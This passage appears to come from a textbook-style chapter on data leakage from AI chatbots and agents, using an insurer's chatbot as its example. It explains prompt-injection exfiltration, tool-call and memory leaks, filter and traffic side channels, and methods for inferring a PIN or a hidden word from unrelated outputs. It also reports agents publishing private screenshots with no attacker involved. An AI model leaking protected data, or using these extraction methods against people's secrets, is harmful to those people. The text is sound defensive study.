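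Agents can publish private material even when no attacker is involved. In the PixelLeak incident of September 2026, agents published more than 13,000 internal screenshots. A filter that searches text can't find a name in a screenshot, because the image stores the name as pixels, not characters. The operator would need software that reads text in images, or a rule against publishing images without approval.

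The decision to use a tool can convey information. In an example from Microsoft, injected instructions make an agent call a tool or not depending on a secret, and the attacker can see some effect of the call. Suppose the attacker can tell whether the chatbot has requested a certain form. If the chatbot requests it only when Pell has diabetes, the attacker learns the diagnosis, even though the request is identical for every customer. Checking the contents of the request wouldn't reveal the leak, so the operator has to know what influenced the decision to make it.

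### Leakage by channel

Huang and colleagues compared several of these routes in one experiment. They distinguished the private items an agent takes into its context from those an attacker can recover from what the agent shows. An agent may use a record without revealing it, so counting the records it has read would overstate the leakage.

The researchers built four test systems. Two were agents with 200 stored memories each, one based on a medical-records agent and the other on a web-browsing agent. The third answered questions from a set of five documents, and the fourth used tools and had five private items. The attacker was a user who could send messages but couldn't inspect the system. In each setting, they sent 30 queries and repeated the test five times on each of five models, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek.

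For the tool system, they measured two channels separately. Private data could appear in the arguments of a tool call, which are the details that the model fills in, or in a tool's result that the agent then repeated to the attacker. The ranges below cover the five models:

| Channel | Attempts that revealed at least one item | Attempts that revealed every item in use |
|---|---|---|
| Memory, both agents | 100% | 100% |
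| Retrieved documents | 80–98% | 0–21% |
| Tool-call arguments | 27–100% | 26–100% |
| Repeated tool results | 37–100% | 36–100% |

Three of the models would have scored perfectly on retrieved documents in a test that counted only complete leaks, even though each revealed something in 80% of attempts. MiniMax-M2.5 showed a larger gap between partial and complete leaks when it retrieved four documents instead of two, revealing something in every attempt but everything in only about 6%.

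Leakage through tools depended heavily on the model. Two MiniMax models and one Qwen model leaked somewhat more often when repeating a tool's results than through the arguments they sent to it, but Qwen's score for arguments varied so much between runs that its difference means little. DeepSeek leaked in every attempt through both channels. GPT-4o revealed at least one item through arguments in 99% of attempts, but revealed every item in only 49%. When it repeated the tool's result, it revealed every item every time. An insurer could reduce leaks through results by not letting the agent repeat raw tool results to users.

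Huang and colleagues also removed the explicit requests for private data from the prompts for the tool system, leaving only the ordinary task. Leakage fell to between 0% and 7%, so most of the leaks in the main test happened because the prompts asked for the data. This is reassuring about normal use of this system, though agents in other studies overshared during ordinary office work.

The researchers read 200 outputs from the main experiments to see what exact matching missed, and judged that 100 revealed something useful to an attacker. Exact matching found 88 of these. In the other 12, the agent had paraphrased or shortened the private item.

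The 12% miss rate comes from attacks that asked for the items themselves and weren't designed to evade a filter. An attacker who asked for a translation or a code would probably get data past the filter much more often. The document and tool systems were also small and artificial, so the percentages are more useful for comparing channels than for predicting leaks in a real product.

### The lethal trifecta

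Willison uses the term "lethal trifecta" for three abilities that together let an attacker steal data from an agent:

- access to private data
- exposure to untrusted content, meaning any text or picture that an attacker could have written
- a way to communicate with the outside

EchoLeak depended on Copilot being able to read internal files, retrieve email from strangers, and write replies that could make a browser contact other servers. If an agent has no access to private data, an attacker can't steal any through it. If it never reads untrusted content, an outsider can't plant instructions, and if it can't send data to outside servers, the attacker can't receive what it reads.

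By June 2025 Willison had listed 17 cases of this kind, involving products from OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, Anthropic and others. He found that vendors had fixed almost all of them promptly, usually by closing the outgoing route. This is often the least disruptive fix, because people use these assistants to read their email and work with their files. But closing one route leaves any others open, and companies keep adding features that can create new ones. ReLeak's second and third attacks, for example, depended on Copilot's ability to save files and run code.

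The defences described by Microsoft and Anthropic each act on one part of the trifecta, and most only weaken it:

| Defence | Part it acts on | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restricting which files the assistant can open | Private data | It can leak the files it still needs |
| Marking or screening outside text | Untrusted content | Some instructions get through |
| Blocking outside pictures and links | Communication | Other tools can send data |
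| Allowing only approved addresses | Communication | The choice of address can carry data |
| Asking the user before sending | Communication | The user may not notice the data |

Spotlighting, a Microsoft method, marks outside text by putting a symbol between the words or converting the whole text to base64. The system tells the model not to follow instructions in text marked this way. The model can still read the text, but has a clearer sign of where it came from. Microsoft says such methods only reduce the risk, and it designs its products assuming that some injections will succeed.

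Willison is much more sceptical of products that detect attacks, including those that claim to catch 95% of them. An attacker can try again with different wording. If each attempt had an independent 5% chance of getting through, the chance of at least one success would be just over 50% after 14 attempts and more than 99% after 100. Real attempts aren't fully independent, since a detector that catches one email will probably catch similar ones, but sending another email takes almost no effort.

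Asking the user for approval works better when the user can see exactly what data will be sent. In Outlook, Copilot can draft an email, but the user has to approve the text and send it. That works well for a short message to a colleague. It wouldn't have helped much with Paul's attack, because each request would have looked like an ordinary link on a coffee shop's website, and people who have to approve dozens of requests tend to stop reading them.

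A string-level filter doesn't remove any part of the trifecta. The agent can still read Pell's record, follow instructions in a stranger's letter and contact another server. The filter blocks the record only in the forms and places it checks. Removing one part completely is a better defence against an outsider who plants instructions. It gives less protection when the attacker is the user, whose own messages are the untrusted content and who can read the reply directly. Removing untrusted content would also not have prevented PixelLeak, where the agents published the screenshots without an attacker's instructions.

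## Refusals, timing and replies that never mention the secret

Even if the insurer blocked outside pictures, removed the chatbot's tools and checked the text of every reply, a recipient could still learn something from when the chatbot refuses, how quickly it replies or which numbers it picks. Computer scientists have studied such leaks for more than fifty years. Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, imagined a customer who gives private data to someone else's program, which needs the data to do its job. The confinement problem is how to be certain that the program can't pass the data to the program's owner.

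Some of the leaks on Lampson's list are easy to foresee, such as saving the data in a file the owner can open. Others use something the owner has to receive anyway. For example, the program could encode data in the amount of its bill. Lampson estimated that a strict format for bills would reduce this leak to a few bits or tens of bits, but Joan Pell's PIN, 4071, has only 13.3 bits and might still fit.

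The program could also alternate between heavy calculation and reading from disk, and another program on the same computer would detect the changes in speed. Lampson called this a covert channel, meaning a channel not intended for sending information. Even if the effect is very faint, the sender can repeat the message until the errors average out, though this may take a long time.

Lampson proposed letting the customer decide in advance what goes into each channel, for instance by fixing the bill and the running time. Because fixing the running time can slow the program down, Lampson also suggested accepting some leakage but limiting the number of bits. Chatbot designers also have to choose between fixing what goes into a channel and limiting how much it leaks.

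Unlike covert channels, many side channels have no sender. In the experiments below, nobody tells the model to transmit the secret, and in many of them the model is told to protect it.

### What a blocked reply gives away

A string-level filter can be a side channel, because anyone who sees it block a reply learns something about its list. Suppose the insurer's chatbot will repeat any four-digit number a stranger types except 4071. The stranger can guess that 4071 is protected. In 2024, ChatGPT users discovered names on its block list in a similar way.

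If the filter searches only for PINs in the current context, a blocked number almost certainly belongs to the customer whose record is open. Searching for every customer's PIN would hide which customer the blocked number belongs to, but cause far more false alarms.

Debenedetti, Severi and colleagues (2023), in *Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems*, studied filters that stop a model from reproducing its training data, such as MemFree. If a model with such a filter writes a passage long enough to trigger it, the passage can't have been in the training data. If the model doesn't write the passage, the filter may have blocked it, or the passage may just have been an unlikely continuation. To rule out most of the second possibility, the researchers gave the model a context in which the passage was by far the most likely continuation. If the model still didn't write it, the filter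 had almost certainly blocked it for being in the training data.

This gives an attacker a yes/no test for any guess about the training data. Someone who knows how a document begins can use the test to find the rest, one token at a time. Debenedetti and colleagues tried this on GPT-Neo models with a simulated filter that blocked every run of 20 tokens from the training data. They added 1,000 private keys to the filter's list. A private key is a long, random string that lets its owner log in to a server.

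The researchers never trained the models on these keys, so the models couldn't have memorised them. Starting from the standard first line of a key file, the attack recovered about 90% of the keys, with an average of 338,000 to 376,000 queries per key. The largest model had more than twenty times as many parameters as the smallest, but the success rates differed by only half a percentage point, as one would expect if the information came from the filter.

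The test was right about a single token more than 99.9% of the time. But more than 10,000 tokens could come next, so even an error rate of 0.1% would leave about ten wrong candidates alongside the right one. The attack followed each candidate until no next token passed the test, then went back and tried another. It tried common tokens first.

A company would probably notice hundreds of thousands of queries from one user, but finding a four-digit PIN takes far fewer because there are only 10,000 to try.

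Debenedetti and colleagues also tested GitHub's Copilot without knowing how its filter worked. They checked which changes to a popular programming library Copilot could write with the filter on. It could write all the changes made after October 2021, so they concluded that its training data ended at about that time. The code was already public and the test harmed nobody's privacy, but it showed that the inference works on a commercial filter.

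Training the model with differential privacy wouldn't prevent these leaks, because the filter uses the original data directly. Hiding the refusal doesn't necessarily help either. MemFree never refuses, but an attacker can still notice that the expected token is missing.

Filters that compare requests from different users can reveal what those users asked. To catch attackers with several accounts, one published defence for image classifiers stored a fingerprint of every submitted image and rejected near-copies. Debenedetti and colleagues submitted 2,000 images, half of which other simulated users had already sent, and used the rejections to identify which half without any errors. A shared disclosure budget for Pell's PIN has a similar weakness, because a stranger who finds the budget used up learns that somebody has been asking about the PIN.

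A refusal reveals nothing about protected data if the system doesn't consult that data when deciding whether to refuse, as in the query auditing method of Kenthapadi and colleagues. The insurer could do this by blocking every four-digit number in every reply, but then the chatbot couldn't tell any customer that a bill is $4071.

### What encrypted traffic gives away

An eavesdropper doesn't have to take part in the conversation at all. Someone who runs a café's Wi-Fi, or works for Pell's internet provider, can record the data passing between her browser and the chatbot. TLS, the standard encryption for websites, makes the contents unreadable but doesn't hide their size:

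> size of encrypted message = size of original message + a constant

Most chatbots stream their replies, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it, so the eavesdropper sees the size of each piece and the time between pieces. If Pell asks a yes/no question, the size can reveal the answer, because "Yes" is one character longer than "No". An output filter can't prevent this, because it isn't meant to block a reply that Pell is entitled to.

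*Whisper Leak* (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025) describes a 2024 attack by Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky that calculated the length of each token from the message sizes. Few sensible sentences fit a given sequence of lengths, such as 4, 5, 3, 1 and 6 characters, and a specially trained language model suggested ones that did. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, responded by adding text of random length to each message.

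Grouping tokens also hides their individual lengths, and some providers already did this. McDonald and Bar Or, who work at Microsoft, showed that an eavesdropper could often identify the topic anyway. They wrote 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, sent each one 100 times to 28 models, and mixed these with up to 11,716 unrelated questions from Quora. They trained programs to recognise the money-laundering conversations from sizes and timing alone, and tested them on versions of the question that they had left out of training.

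Each attack's score measures how well it found the target conversations without raising false alarms. A perfect attack scores 100%, and guessing scores about 50%. The best attack scored above 97% on 17 of the 28 models. It scored between 82% and 84% on Google's Gemini models, and between 71% and 78% on Amazon's Nova models.

A real eavesdropper would have to find conversations on a rare topic among a huge number of others. For 17 models, McDonald and Bar Or projected that an eavesdropper could identify a fifth of the target conversations with no false alarms, even if only one in every 10,001 conversations was a target.

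That projection goes further than the data can support. A program that raised no false alarms in 11,716 conversations might still raise one in every 10,000. If it also caught a fifth of the targets, five out of every six conversations it flagged would be false alarms. Microsoft's blog post about the research, *Whisper Leak* (2025), acknowledges that the volume and variety of the test data limit these estimates. But attacks improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper could also watch the same person over many conversations.

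The researchers tested three defences. These are the results for GPT-4o-mini, which remained more vulnerable than most models:

| Defence | Attack score before | Attack score after |
|---|---|---|
| Adding text of random length | 97.5% | 92.9% |
| Sending tokens in groups of five | 98.2% | 94.8% |
| Adding fake messages | 98.1% | 93.3% |

Grouping tokens worked much better on most of the other models. Fake messages let the reply appear at full speed but typically doubled or tripled the traffic.

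A score of 93% can still mean many false alarms when the topic is rare. One model scored 93.4% without any defence. In the projection for that model, an eavesdropper who wanted to catch a tenth of the target conversations would get more than 40 false alarms for each correct one. Microsoft judged that random padding had reduced the danger on its own service enough that the attack was no longer a practical risk.

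McDonald and Bar Or started notifying providers in June 2025. OpenAI and xAI made changes in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. OpenAI's fix adds a field of random text to each message, and Microsoft later copied it. Some other providers declined to act or didn't answer. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack in practice.

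Padding hides sizes but not timing, which can reveal information about a reply when providers use shortcuts to make models faster. In speculative decoding, a quick method guesses several tokens ahead and the main model checks them. Correct guesses arrive in bursts, so the timing of the reply depends on its text. Schneier's *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* quotes researchers who used these patterns to tell which of 50 prompts a user had sent. With the model's randomness at a typical setting, they were right between 24% and 99.6% of the time, depending on the shortcut, compared with 2% for random guessing.

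Another shortcut is to save the computation done for one user's prompt and reuse it when someone sends a similar one. The second reply arrives faster, so the second user can infer that someone else has already sent a similar prompt. McDonald and Bar Or cite a 2024 attack that used this difference in timing to work out other people's prompts.

The most reliable defence against traffic analysis, close to what Lampson proposed, is for the insurer to send messages of one fixed size at fixed intervals, whatever the reply says. This uses more bandwidth and makes customers wait longer. Sending each reply all at once is simpler and hides the rhythm, but the eavesdropper can still see the reply's length unless the insurer also pads it.

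### Guessing a secret from unrelated replies

A model produces each token from everything in its context, so a secret can affect a reply about something else. Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026), in *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, tested this with a guessing game:

1. The researchers put a secret in a model's context and tell the model never to reveal it.
2. An attacker sends ordinary requests and reads the replies.
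3. The attacker guesses something about the secret, such as its first digit.

The attacker prepares by using the public version of the same model with made-up secrets. From the results, the attacker estimates how likely each reply is for each possible secret. In the game, the best guess is the value b that gives the largest product

> Pr(reply 1 | b) × Pr(reply 2 | b) × … × Pr(reply k | b).

Fairoze and colleagues trained small language models to make this estimate. They tested eight commercial models, all of which had refused every direct request for the secret. Most of the successful attacks were requests for lists of random numbers.

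The attacker recovered every two-digit secret in the test from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. With four-digit secrets, the attacker recovered the whole secret 82% of the time from Claude and 44% from Gemini, compared with 0.01% for guessing. Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano leaked nothing measurable about secrets of four or more digits.

These are best cases, because each figure comes from the request and guessing method that worked best for that model. The 82% for Claude came from choosing each request based on the digits already guessed. With fixed requests, the figure was 44%.

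Replies to requests for stories, recipes and quizzes revealed nothing detectable about two-digit secrets. In a separate test, Fairoze and colleagues used a one-digit secret, which is easier to guess, and looked for traces of it in replies to 178 requests from real users. They deleted every digit from the replies before analysing them. For all six models, at least one method still identified the secret more often than chance. The best method for Claude Opus 4.6 was right 61% of the time, compared with 10% for guessing. The remaining clues were in the wording, style and length, so a filter that removed all numbers would have missed them.

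**Facts about a person.** Fairoze and colleagues also trained a program to detect whether a particular personal memory had been in Claude's context when it wrote a routine email or document. They compared it with a second model that read the text and looked for the memory, which is a kind of meaning-level check. They measured each method's advantage, which is the share of memories it correctly detected minus the share of absent memories it wrongly reported:

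| Method | Memories detected | False reports | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model reading the text | 8.2% | 2.4% | 0.058 |
| Trained program | 63.8% | 31.9% | 0.319 |

In one case, the memory was that the user had read two books about adoption. Claude's email about the user's productivity at work didn't mention adoption, but the trained program detected that the memory had been present.

The program's many false reports make a single result weak evidence. Suppose it worked equally well on diagnoses and one customer in ten had type 2 diabetes. A positive result would raise the probability that Pell had it from 10% to about 18%. Four positive results would raise it to about 64% if they were independent, but replies from one model about one person probably aren't. When Fairoze and colleagues set the program to make as few false reports as the text-reading model, it detected 14% of the memories,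 while the text-reading model detected 8.2%. The test covered only one invented user.

### Why protecting a number can reveal it

Fairoze and colleagues suggest that much of the leakage comes from suppression, meaning that a model told to protect a number avoids writing it even in unrelated lists. They measure this as

> suppression = 1 − (how often the model writes the secret) / (how often chance would produce it).

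A score of 1 means the secret never appears, and 0 means it appears as often as it would by chance. Suppose a model writes 500 random two-digit numbers. Each number has less than a 1% chance of being absent, so if 40 never appears, it is probably the secret. The same test on a four-digit PIN would need about 46,000 numbers. The attack on four-digit secrets used far fewer, so it must also rely on subtler changes, such as avoiding numbers that start with the same digit.

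Several results support the idea. Across the eight models, those that suppressed the secret more also leaked more (rank correlation 0.95), although most of that correlation reflects the gap between the leaky and resistant models. When the researchers put other numbers of the same length in the context, the attacker could recover only the protected number.

The wording of the secrecy instruction also affected how much Claude leaked. When the instruction was a long, formal policy, the attacker recovered 64% of the digits in Claude's two-digit secrets. When it was a brief request to keep the secret private, the attacker recovered 5%, which is worse than random guessing. These figures are uncertain because the attacker had trained on a different instruction and the comparison used only ten secrets. Gemini leaked at nearly the same rate whatever the wording.

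The attack works only if the attacker knows how long the secret is and the instructions single it out as something to protect. A general request to be discreet doesn't give the model a particular number to avoid.

Real contexts also contain other material. One test put a four-digit secret among several other numbers, and the attacker used a simpler method than the one that scored 82%. The attacker recovered the exact secret 1.4% of the time from Claude and 2.3% from Gemini. When the researchers put the secret in a cluttered file of personal notes, those rates fell to 0.3% for Claude and 1.2% for Gemini. A rate of 0.3% is 30 times better than guessing, but an attacker with one attempt would still nearly always fail.

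### Recovering a PIN with the model's weights

An attacker can do more with an open model, because anyone can download its weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Bhardwaj, Kaya and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Leak Secrets Through Unrelated Outputs*, put a four-digit PIN in the instructions of Qwen3-8B and asked for lists of ten random even numbers. The attacker knew the instructions apart from the PIN. For a candidate PIN s, the attacker put s into the instructions and calculated how probable the observed lists would have been:

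> score(s) = the sum, over all lists, of the average log Pr(token | instructions with s, earlier tokens).

The attacker uses an average to score each possible secret, and the one with the highest score is the best guess. PromptKeeper calculates almost the same average to detect leaks.

The researchers discarded any list that contained the PIN, a rearrangement of its digits or a number that differed from it in only one digit. This rule is stricter than almost any practical filter. From about 20 of the remaining lists, the attacker identified 24 of 50 PINs (48%) exactly. The correct PIN was among the top five guesses for 36 of them and among the top ten for 42, so an attacker who could try several PINs would succeed more often.

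The attack was much weaker on other models. In small tests it recovered one of six PINs from Phi-3.5-Mini and none of six from OLMo-2-7B. It also worked less well when the attacker scored Qwen's lists with a similar model instead of Qwen's own weights.

Bhardwaj and colleagues tried several secrecy instructions in an easier test, where the attacker used one list to choose between four PINs and no PIN at all:

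| Instruction to the model | Correct guesses (chance: 20%) |
|---|---|
| Do not reveal the password | 79.2% |
| Do not let it affect the numbers | 60.0% |
| Act as if there is no password | 50.4% |
| The output will be audited for leaks | 44.0% |

Stronger instructions reduced leakage here, whereas the long policy increased it for Claude. The two results don't contradict each other, because the models and attacks were different. The wording may also have mattered, since the long policy concentrated on keeping the value out of the text, while two of the instructions in the table told the model to ignore the value. An operator can't assume that a stronger warning will help without testing it on the model they use.

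The researchers also added random noise to the probabilities of 22 number tokens. The attacker recovered four of six PINs without noise, one with moderate noise and none with strong noise. However, the runs with noise used a more compressed version of the model, which may account for some of the difference. Bhardwaj and colleagues don't claim to have shown that the defence works. The strong noise also made the model 24% worse at predicting ordinary text, as measured by perplexity.

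### Stories about a forbidden word

Random numbers are an unusual thing to ask for, but people often ask models for stories. Holtzman and West (2026), in *Can You Keep a Secret?*, gave seven models a secret word, told them not to mention it or hint at it, and asked for a short story. A second copy of the model then read two stories and picked the one whose writer had been given a particular word. Guessing would be right half the time. The researchers repeated this with a stronger instruction to avoid any theme or image connected with the word:

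| Model | Told not to reveal the word | Told to avoid anything related |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 4 Maverick | 79.3% | 26.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 78.1% | 25.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 77.6% | 47.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 70.5% | 26.0% |
| Grok 4 | 63.9% | 30.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 44.6% | 21.0% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.9% | 8.8% |

The secret word never appeared in the stories, so an exact-match filter would have passed all of them. When the word was "violin", Claude Sonnet wrote about finding an old stringed instrument and its bow.

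A score well below 50% also reveals information. With Claude Opus under the stronger instruction, someone who always chose the opposite story would be right 75% of the time. When Opus had to avoid "patience", it wrote about a man smashing plates and driving too fast. Under the same instruction, Claude Sonnet wrote about lighthouses in at least 10 of its 15 stories, but not in the one where the secret word was "lighthouse".

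The stronger instruction did make it harder to name the word without options to choose from. The second copy named the exact word within 20 guesses in 45 of 210 attempts under the ordinary instruction, but in only 2 of 210 under the stronger one. The situation of a recipient who already suspects something specific, such as a diabetes diagnosis, is closer to the first test, because they only have to check one possibility.

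Models leaked little or nothing when they had little freedom in what to write. Claude Opus told the same joke about atoms for 11 of the 15 words, so the jokes revealed almost nothing. In five-paragraph essays, only Llama leaked clearly. When Bhardwaj and colleagues asked for numbers from 1 to 10, the lists were nearly identical whatever the PIN, and the attacker did no better than chance, as expected from the counting limit of log2(N) bits.

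Holtzman and West also tried telling the models to focus on a decoy word. With Llama, the chance of identifying the real secret fell from 79% to 51%, while the decoy was detectable 71% of the time. The decoy didn't help with Sonnet. The secrets were single words in very short instructions, so they probably influenced the stories more than one fact would in a long customer record.

### From test models to the insurer's chatbot

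The traffic experiments are the closest to everyday use, because McDonald and Bar Or recorded real connections to commercial services. Pell's insurer would be at risk if it streamed replies without padding. An eavesdropper would probably learn the subject of a conversation but not Pell's PIN, though the subject may itself be private when someone asks a health insurer about diabetes.

Attacks that infer a secret from unrelated replies need more favourable conditions. A stranger must reach a chatbot that has Pell's PIN in its context, which could happen if the insurer lets the model check callers' PINs. The chatbot must also write lists of random numbers on request. A support chatbot that discusses only claims would refuse most such requests, and a secret is less likely to show in its short, factual replies.

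Limiting the number of messages would stop the attack on private keys, which needs hundreds of thousands of queries to the filtered system. It would do little against Fairoze and colleagues' best attack on four-digit secrets, which sends the insurer only about four requests, one for each digit. The attack also makes about 200,000 practice queries, which would cost roughly $5,000 for Claude Opus 4.6, but these all go to the public model. The attacker could then reuse the same preparation against other companies that run the model.

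It isn't clear whether newer models will leak more. Holtzman and West found that larger models leaked more than small ones in both the Llama and Gemma families. Fairoze and colleagues argue that leakage grows with ability, partly from a link between a model's public ranking and how little its random numbers vary. That link is based on only eight models, and it is no longer statistically significant if either of two particular models is left out. In the story test, GPT-5.4 leaked much less than Claude Opus 4.6, at least to the models that read its stories.

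The insurer can have ordinary software check the PIN and send the model only the result, match or no match. The replies then can't reveal the digits, because the model never receives them. Pell's diagnosis is harder to withhold from the model, since it may need the diagnosis to answer her questions about treatment.

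## Defining disclosure by what a recipient could learn

If the insurer's model never receives Joan Pell's PIN, 4071, its replies will be the same whatever the PIN is. In 1982 Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer turned this idea into a definition of security, which they called noninterference, for computers shared by people with different security clearances. SRI, the institute whose researchers developed the theory, explains that secret users don't interfere with ordinary users if nothing the secret users do can affect what ordinary users later see.

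To apply the original test, you delete the secret users' commands and check that ordinary users would notice no difference. This suits an officer typing orders into a shared computer, but not a PIN that was in the database from the start, because there is no command to delete. A later version of the definition changes the protected value instead. Let v be that value, let x be everything else that affects the run, such as a stranger's messages, and let Out_r(v, x) be everything that recipient r observes. The system satisfies noninterference if

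> for all v, v′ and x: Out_r(v, x) = Out_r(v′, x).

In words, the recipient must observe exactly the same thing in any two runs that differ only in the protected value. "Everything that r observes" has to include refusals, the length and timing of replies, and any requests that reach r's server. If an analyst leaves timing out of Out_r, a system can satisfy the formula and still reveal the PIN through timing.

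### Systems that answer at random

Language models usually pick their words partly at random, so two runs can differ even when the PIN is the same. For such systems the definition compares probabilities. For all v, v′ and x, and for every possible output y,

> Pr(y | v, x) = Pr(y | v′, x).

A chatbot's outputs can reveal a lot about a secret even if every output is possible whatever the secret is. Suppose a stranger asks the chatbot for a digit. It gives the first digit of Pell's PIN 90% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the ten digits at random. Any digit can appear whatever the PIN is, but a stranger who had no idea of the PIN before seeing a 4 can be 91% sure that it starts with 4.

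*Hyperproperties* (Clarkson and Schneider, 2009) restates an older definition, generalized noninterference, which is based only on what is possible. It requires that anything ordinary users might see could also have happened with any other secret input, and the chatbot that gives away the first digit would meet this requirement.

Another weakness of definitions of this kind is that a program can satisfy one and then leak once its behaviour is narrowed. In an example from Clarkson and Schneider, a specification lets a program output 0, 1 or the value of a secret bit. Whatever the secret is, the possible outputs are 0 and 1. If a programmer makes the program always output the secret bit, it produces only outputs that were already allowed, but it now reveals the secret every time. Narrowing a program's behaviour like this can't break an ordinary ban, such as "never delete a file". *Mathematical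 Models of Computer Security* makes the same contrast and concludes that nobody can define security just by outlawing certain behaviours.

Changing the randomness of a chatbot's replies is a similar step. An operator who has tested for leaks at one setting should repeat the tests at another.

A stricter rule, observational determinism, avoids the problem. It requires that any two runs that start the same for ordinary users also continue the same for them. Removing some of the permitted runs can't create a mismatch between those that remain. But a chatbot that followed this rule would have to give up all randomness visible to ordinary users.

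### Why no check on a single output is enough

Suppose the chatbot says "blue" to a stranger. Whether that reveals anything about Pell's PIN depends on what the chatbot would have said if the PIN had been different:

| Chatbot | Reply if the PIN is odd | Reply if the PIN is even | What the stranger learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | blue | blue | Nothing |
| B | blue | red | Whether the PIN is odd, one bit |
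| C | red | red | Nothing |

A filter that examines only the word "blue" can't tell chatbot A from chatbot B. Knowing the PIN doesn't help either. Suppose a rule judges each combination of PIN and reply separately, and allows the two harmless chatbots:

1. To allow A, the rule has to permit "blue" with an odd PIN.
2. To allow C, it has to permit "red" with an even PIN.
3. B never produces any other combination, so the rule allows B too.

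Any such rule therefore either allows a chatbot that leaks or forbids one that doesn't.

Clarkson and Schneider generalise this distinction. A property of single runs is a set of permitted runs, and a system satisfies it if all its runs are in the set. The string rule is one such property, and their example "The system may not write to the network after reading from a file" is another. A hyperproperty is a set of permitted systems, with each system represented by all the runs it could produce. Noninterference is a hyperproperty because whether one run is acceptable depends on which other runs exist.

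Hyperproperties can also cover requirements unrelated to secrecy, such as a limit on a website's average response time over all runs, since one slow response may be fine if the rest are fast. Clarkson and Schneider found that every information-flow policy they examined was a hyperproperty and not a property of single runs. They don't claim that this is always true, because researchers disagree about what counts as an information-flow policy.

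If a system has no randomness, a tester can prove that it leaks by finding two runs that differ only in the PIN but produce different replies. Proving that it doesn't leak is much harder, because a tester could try all 10,000 PINs with one message, but there is practically no limit to the messages a stranger might send. If the system does use randomness, the tester also has to repeat each run many times and compare how often each reply appears.

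A filter can still guarantee noninterference at runtime by applying a stricter rule than necessary to each individual run. The insurer could adapt the network rule and send a stranger nothing more once the model has opened Pell's record. Everything sent earlier is independent of the record, provided the decision to open it doesn't depend on the record either. However, the filter would also block chatbot A's harmless "blue" if the record were open.

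Such a filter has to act on whether the model has opened the record, not on what the record contains. A filter that blocks only replies containing 4071 behaves differently for different PINs, so it violates noninterference itself. Systems that label data and track the labels apply a finer-grained version of the stricter rule.

### What the recipient still considers possible

The same requirement can be put in terms of knowledge. Before the conversation, a stranger considers some set of PINs possible, here all 10,000. Call this set K₀. After observing y, the stranger can rule out every PIN that could not have led to y:

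> K(y) = the values in K₀ for which some run would show the recipient y.

K(y) must equal K₀ for every y. Chatbot A leaves the stranger with 10,000 candidates, while B leaves 5,000. The calculation assumes that the stranger knows how the chatbot works, a sensible precaution for any system the public can experiment with.

For a system without randomness, this rule is equivalent to noninterference if the PIN is unrelated to anything else the replies depend on. When every PIN leads to the same reply, no reply can rule out any PIN, but when two PINs lead to different replies, each reply rules out at least one of them.

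With randomness, counting candidates isn't enough. The chatbot that gives the first digit 90% of the time never rules out a single PIN, yet it reveals a great deal. The rule for random systems is that the recipient's probabilities must stay the same, so Pr(v | y) = Pr(v). By Bayes' theorem,

> Pr(v | y) = Pr(v) × Pr(y | v) / Pr(y).

If y is equally likely for every v, the last two terms cancel and the probability doesn't change. So when the outputs have the same distribution for every PIN, seeing one doesn't change what the stranger believes about the PIN, whatever they believed before.

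The two definitions can give different results for Pell's diagnosis because it is connected with other facts in her record. To test for noninterference, an engineer might change "type 2 diabetes" to "none" and leave the rest of her record unchanged, including her claims for metformin and a retinal scan. A reply that lists those claims would be the same in both runs and would pass the test, but a stranger could still infer the diagnosis from it.

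The engineer can repair the test by changing the claims along with the diagnosis, or by protecting the whole record. Either way, somebody has to decide which facts depend on which. There may be many such dependencies, given how much the language models tested by Staab and colleagues inferred from ordinary Reddit comments.

The insurer cannot control everything people learn about Pell. If a medical journal reported that half of all bakers have diabetes, anyone who knew Pell's job would revise their guess about her, even if she had never been a customer. Noninterference requires only that the system's output not depend on her data. The insurer can keep this narrower promise, even though it cannot promise that nobody will learn Pell's diagnosis.

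### Saying what may be released

Noninterference would forbid the insurer from checking a PIN. When a caller types four digits, the system has to answer "correct" for one PIN and "incorrect" for the others, so the answer depends on the secret. Even a wrong guess cuts the candidates from 10,000 to 9,999. Noninterference would also forbid publishing how many customers have diabetes, because the total depends on Pell's record.

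A declassification policy makes exceptions by stating which information may be released. Let f(v) be the permitted information. The weaker rule is that

> if f(v) = f(v′), then Out_r(v, x) = Out_r(v′, x).

For the PIN check, f(v) is the answer to "Is v the number the caller typed?" If the caller types 4070, the answer is "no" for the other 9,999 possible values of v, so the system must behave identically for all of them. It must not reveal that three of the digits were right or take longer to reject a guess that is nearly right. The caller may rule out only the PINs that f(v) rules out.

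The rule doesn't limit the number of guesses, and a caller who can try all 10,000 will find the PIN. A policy therefore needs conditions as well. In *Dimensions and Principles of Declassification* (2005), Andrei Sabelfeld and David Sands sort such policies by four questions, which the insurer might answer like this for Pell's diagnosis:

| Question | A possible rule |
|---|---|
| What may be released? | The name of the condition, but not the test results |
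| Who may receive it? | Pell's doctor |
| Where in the software can the release happen? | Only in the program that writes referral letters |
| When? | After Pell has agreed, and until she withdraws her consent |

A policy that covers only some of these questions can leave a gap. Suppose the insurer lets its software release the average claim of 1,000 customers. A faulty or malicious program could first copy Pell's claim over the other 999, and the "average" would be her exact claim. The formula rules this out if f is the average of the original claims, because two sets of records with the same average must produce the same output even if Pell's claim differs between them.

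But a formula can't protect private data if the policy permits too much. If the insurer declassifies totals for any large group, someone can get Pell's figure by subtracting the total for a group without Pell from the total for the same group with Pell, as with the town's 31 and 30 diabetics.

Prompt injection creates a different danger, because an attacker may influence the decision to release something. Robust declassification addresses this by requiring that an attacker who can interfere with the system learn no more than one who can only watch. If a stranger's letter could make the chatbot act as if Pell had agreed to share her diagnosis, the system would fail this test, even if its policy correctly required her consent.

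### Contextual integrity

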